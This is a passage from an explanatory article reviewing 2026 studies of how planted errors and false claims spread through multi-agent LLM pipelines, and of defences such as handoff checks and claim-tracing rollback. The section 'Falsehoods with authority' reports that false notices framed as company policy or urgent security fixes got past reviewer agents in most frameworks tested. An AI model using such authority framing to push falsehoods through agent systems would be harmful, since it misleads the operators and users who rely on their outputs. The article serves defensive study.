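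*P*(survival) = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃

Their estimates of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% multiply to 10.6%, but 16.2% of errors survived in the experiment. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to errors that the checks missed when agents rounded or reformatted numbers.

### How detection declined along the chain

The experiments used 140 questions with known answers about company filings. Software planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output before the analyst read it, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The Boeing figure is off by 12.8%, a smaller error than any of the planted dollar errors.

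Singh and Pawar then looked for the errors in each agent's output, both by asking GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims without giving it the filings and by running a simple program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
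| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into ratios. The reviewer's editing made almost no difference.

Stronger models catch more errors, but not all of them. Of five models that examined the researcher's output, the weakest found 51.4% of the errors and the best, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0%. Wrong dollar amounts were harder to spot than wrong percentages because they can still be plausible. For example, $71.2 billion is a believable cost for a company the size of Boeing.

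### What the final check could do

In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash played all four roles, and the program checked the work at every handoff, once at the end, or not at all.

| | No checks | One check at the end | A check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Score for internal consistency (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

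The experiment does not fully support Singh and Pawar's conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than the tool. They reason that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery by the last handoff, but the final check ran after the last agent had finished, so no agent could act on what it found. The check could not have removed any errors, and the difference of 2.3 percentage points is probably due to chance. In the earlier experiment, the program still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output, so a final check that sent the report back for correction might have removed many of them.

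The figure of 89.3% is also misleading. It is what remains after subtracting the errors that the last check flagged, apparently as a share of all 346, including those that earlier checks had already removed. The published percentages allow a rough recalculation using only the errors still in the text:

| Handoff | Errors still in the text | Errors flagged | Share that escaped | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
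| Researcher to analyst | 335 | 261 | 22% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to writer | 243 | 179 | 26% | 48.3% |
| Writer to reviewer | 85 | 37 | 56% | 89.3% |

This assumes that every flag was for an error still in the text. Errors do become harder to catch along the chain, but the published figures overstate how much.

### Where to put the checks

Singh and Pawar advise developers to check the first handoff first, then the second, and to skip the third if money is short. The first check alone flagged 75.4% of the errors, and all three together flagged only 76.9%. They also recommend a check wherever several agents' work is combined. If agents share a memory, the check should come before anything enters it, because a stored error reaches every agent that later reads it.

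A flagged error does not always disappear, which weakens the case for relying on the first check. The program marked the wrong number and told the next agent to use the corrected one, yet 70.2% of the errors still appeared in the analyst's output. After the second check, the share fell to 24.6%, compared with 65.9% at the same stage without any checks. None of the test runs used the first check alone, so the repeated warnings may have caused much of the reduction.

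The checks took about 0.9 seconds in total, compared with three to five seconds for each agent. Only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct value. The main drawback was gaps in the reports. In 87 of the 266 cases, the next agent removed the wrong number without adding the right one, which lowered the report's consistency score. The model that scored the reports had no access to the filings, so its scores gave no credit for accuracy.

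Outside an experiment, the harder part is getting the right figures, which this program already had. For the bridge, someone would have to connect the first handoff to the county's records.

### When a falsehood grows in a network

The Boeing agents pass their work in one direction, but many agents also reply to one another. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model such groups with equations like those for the spread of disease. They follow one false claim through rounds of messages, using these symbols:

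- *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* accepts the claim in round *t*, which means that it states the claim or relies on it.
- β is the chance that an agent that accepts the claim passes it on to a given listener in one round.
- δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, for example because it corrects itself or checks another source.
- *A* is a grid of zeros and ones, in which *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s messages.
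- ρ(*A*) is the spectral radius of *A*, the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, it is the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step.

The probability for each agent in the next round is

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The first term covers agents that already accept the claim and keep it. The second covers agents that don't yet accept it and hear it from at least one other agent that persuades them. While few agents accept the claim, its spread multiplies by about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) in each round. It therefore grows at first if

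βρ(*A*) > δ

Suppose three agents, with β = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, all talk to one another. Each hears from two others, and ρ(*A*) is 2. If each accepts the claim with a probability of 1%, the probability in the next round is about 0.7 × 1% + 2 × 0.2 × 1% = 1.1%, so it grows by about a tenth per round.

Now suppose the agents form a line with two-way links, so that the two at the ends talk only to the one in the middle. Then ρ(*A*) is √2, or about 1.41, and the factor is 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.41 = 0.98. Over ten rounds at these rates, the claim would grow by a factor of 2.6 in the first group and shrink by about 16% in the second. In the full equation, growth in the first group levels off when each agent accepts the claim with a probability of about 23%.

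The claim's spread also depends on where it starts. When only the middle agent in the line accepts it, an average of 1.1 agents accept it a round later, compared with 0.9 when only an agent at one end does. The claim eventually fades in both cases.

### What the threshold leaves out

The full equation closely matched the spread that Xie and colleagues measured among five agents in four layouts. The test was lenient, because they could adjust both β and δ to fit curves with only four points each. The "claim" was a random codeword, and an agent counted as accepting it if its output contained the code, so the test measured copying rather than persuasion.

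In the best fits, δ was between 0 and 0.025, because agents almost never dropped the codeword. With so little correction, almost any layout in which messages can return to their sender lies above the threshold, so the threshold is little help in judging which of these layouts is safer.

The threshold condition is no more useful for a one-way chain like the Boeing agents. No message comes back, so ρ(*A*) is 0 and the condition predicts that the claim will fade. But in the experiment, the claim reached 92% of the agents. A falsehood can reach the last agent in a short chain long before it would die out. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

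### Falsehoods with authority

To test real software, the team used six popular frameworks to build groups of three or four agents. They placed an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% had. Several groups included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

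In two frameworks with a central manager, a falsehood that began with the manager reached every agent. When it began with an ordinary worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that well-connected agents also spread reliable information, so the manager could be a good place to introduce a correction.

The wording made an even larger difference. A plain false claim in an ordinary message seldom reached the final output, though in the worst case it did so in 46.7% of runs. When the researchers gave the claim apparent authority by presenting it as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the output in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

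Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder, citing a rise from 1.0 to 3.9 in the number of rounds with false content before a correction when it came in round 6 instead of round 2. But a later correction almost by definition leaves more time for such rounds, so this does not measure how hard the agents were to correct. Delay is still a problem. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) notes that a verifier needs several steps to read a claim, find evidence and reply, and the claim keeps spreading during that time.

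### Tracing claims and sending work back

Xie and colleagues built software that sits between the agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with a graph of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the software performs a rollback by blocking the message and returning it to the sender with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the software drops the rejected claim so the work can continue.

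Many claims are neither confirmed nor contradicted. The fastest mode labels these as uncertain and lets them through, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all. The table gives averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack.

| Defence | Final output free of the falsehood | Usable output free of the falsehood | Tokens per usable output | Seconds per usable output |
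|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Tracing, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Tracing, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Tracing, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The strict mode uses nearly three times as many tokens as the fastest one for a gain of five percentage points. Another guard, AGrail, kept the falsehood out of 79% of final outputs, but it often did so by stopping the work, and only 11% of its runs produced a usable result without the falsehood.

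Detection alone did almost nothing. When the researchers removed blocking and rollback from the strict mode, only 3.1% of runs ended without the falsehood, compared with 2.2% with no defence. This version still used 34,991 tokens, nearly five times as many as the undefended system.

Singh and Pawar's checks also let the text through, but they attached an instruction to use the corrected figure, and far fewer errors survived. So a warning can work if the next agent receives it and acts on it. Rollback depends less on the next agent doing so, an advantage that matters more when the false claim looks like an order.

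Rollback still relies on the evidence used for the checks, which came from the team's own knowledge base. If that knowledge base contained a mistake, the software could confirm a false claim and then let every restatement of it pass. The results also varied by framework. In LangGraph, even the strict mode blocked only 76.7% of the false claims presented as security fixes.

### Groups that resist or correct false claims

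Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a misleading passage to one, two or all three agents before they debated questions of common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement. For comparison, they had the same model answer each question three times without discussion, showed it the passage for the same number of those answers, and took the majority answer.

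With one misinformed agent, the debate often reached the right answer, but it was never significantly better than the simple vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse. The other two agents mostly outvoted the misinformed one instead of changing its mind. When two or three agents were misinformed, discussion improved on the simple vote by up to 24 points. But when all three were misinformed, the debate still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen the passage.

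When all three agents had read the false passage and then voted, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points. The warning did no measurable harm when the passage was true, and it doesn't require an answer key. A verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never helped, because the agents had already stated their answers. These results agree with Singh and Pawar's advice to act early.

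Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Cascade* that errors could shrink along a chain. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so later agents may have removed some correct statements along with the doubtful ones.

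Each of these agents saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and language models know these topics well, so a later agent could notice a mistake about photosynthesis. But no later agent in the Boeing chain could know the company's costs without the accounts. Singh and Pawar also used an older and smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, for their detection experiment, but a better model would still have needed the accounts.

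| Study | Could later agents know the answer? | What they read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pawar | Rarely, without the filings | The previous agent's text | 60.7% of planted errors survived without checks |
| Xie and colleagues | Sometimes, but the claim could look like an order | Depended on the framework | Most disguised claims reached the output |
| Becker and colleagues | Often | The question and the debate | An uninformed majority usually prevailed |
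| Jamshidi and colleagues | Usually | The question and all earlier answers | Less unsupported content, slightly lower accuracy |

Using different models in a chain is not enough by itself to stop false claims, partly because separate models often share errors. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) took claims that the available evidence neither supported nor refuted and passed them through five agents running small open models. Each agent had to write a "verified" summary but received nothing to verify it with. When one model did all five steps, 63% of the claims kept their meaning, compared with 31% when five different models took turns. Much of that drop occurred at the fourth model, Mistral 7B, so the result may be due more to that model than to the mixing.

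The researchers then attached a record to each claim, giving its source, evidence and history, and a label for how well supported it was. The shares of claims that kept their meaning rose to 97% and 96%. A later checker would find the original claim and its label instead of reconstructing them from a confidently worded paragraph, though the record did not make the claims truer.

### From small pipelines to open networks

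These survival rates should not be applied to the internet, because they come from groups of at most five agents that researchers built for their tests, mostly with planted errors and known answers. A company that runs a chain of report-writing agents has a setup fairly close to Singh and Pawar's test, and could measure its own rate by planting errors in the same way. An open network differs in ways that could raise or lower the rate.

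*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several dangers that small pipelines leave out. An agent may store a mistake in its memory and later retrieve it as if it were separate confirmation. One operator can also run many agents that repeat the same claim, so that others mistake the repetition for independent agreement. Signed messages would show which accounts sent the claim, but not necessarily that one person controlled them all.

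Rollback is also harder between organisations. Xie and colleagues' software controls the channel between the agents, so it can make an agent rewrite its message. If the haulage firm finds that its agent left out the bridge's repair works, it can correct its own copy, but it can't make the drivers' website correct theirs.

Open networks also have sources of correction that the experiments lacked. Agents can search for evidence, and people with first-hand knowledge can object. For example, a driver at the bridge can read the road sign, and the person Ars Technica misquoted noticed the false quotations after every check before publication had failed. Such corrections raise δ in the model, but none of these experiments measured how often they happen in practice.

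Field evidence would have to come from the logs of working systems. Xie and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs, which sorted the failures into 14 types, including weak verification. The analysis shows that such failures occur, but not how often a false claim survives. Software built by Xie and colleagues can replay old logs to find where a claim entered and which agents repeated it. A company could use it to estimate how often real mistakes survive, at least until its messages enter someone else's system.
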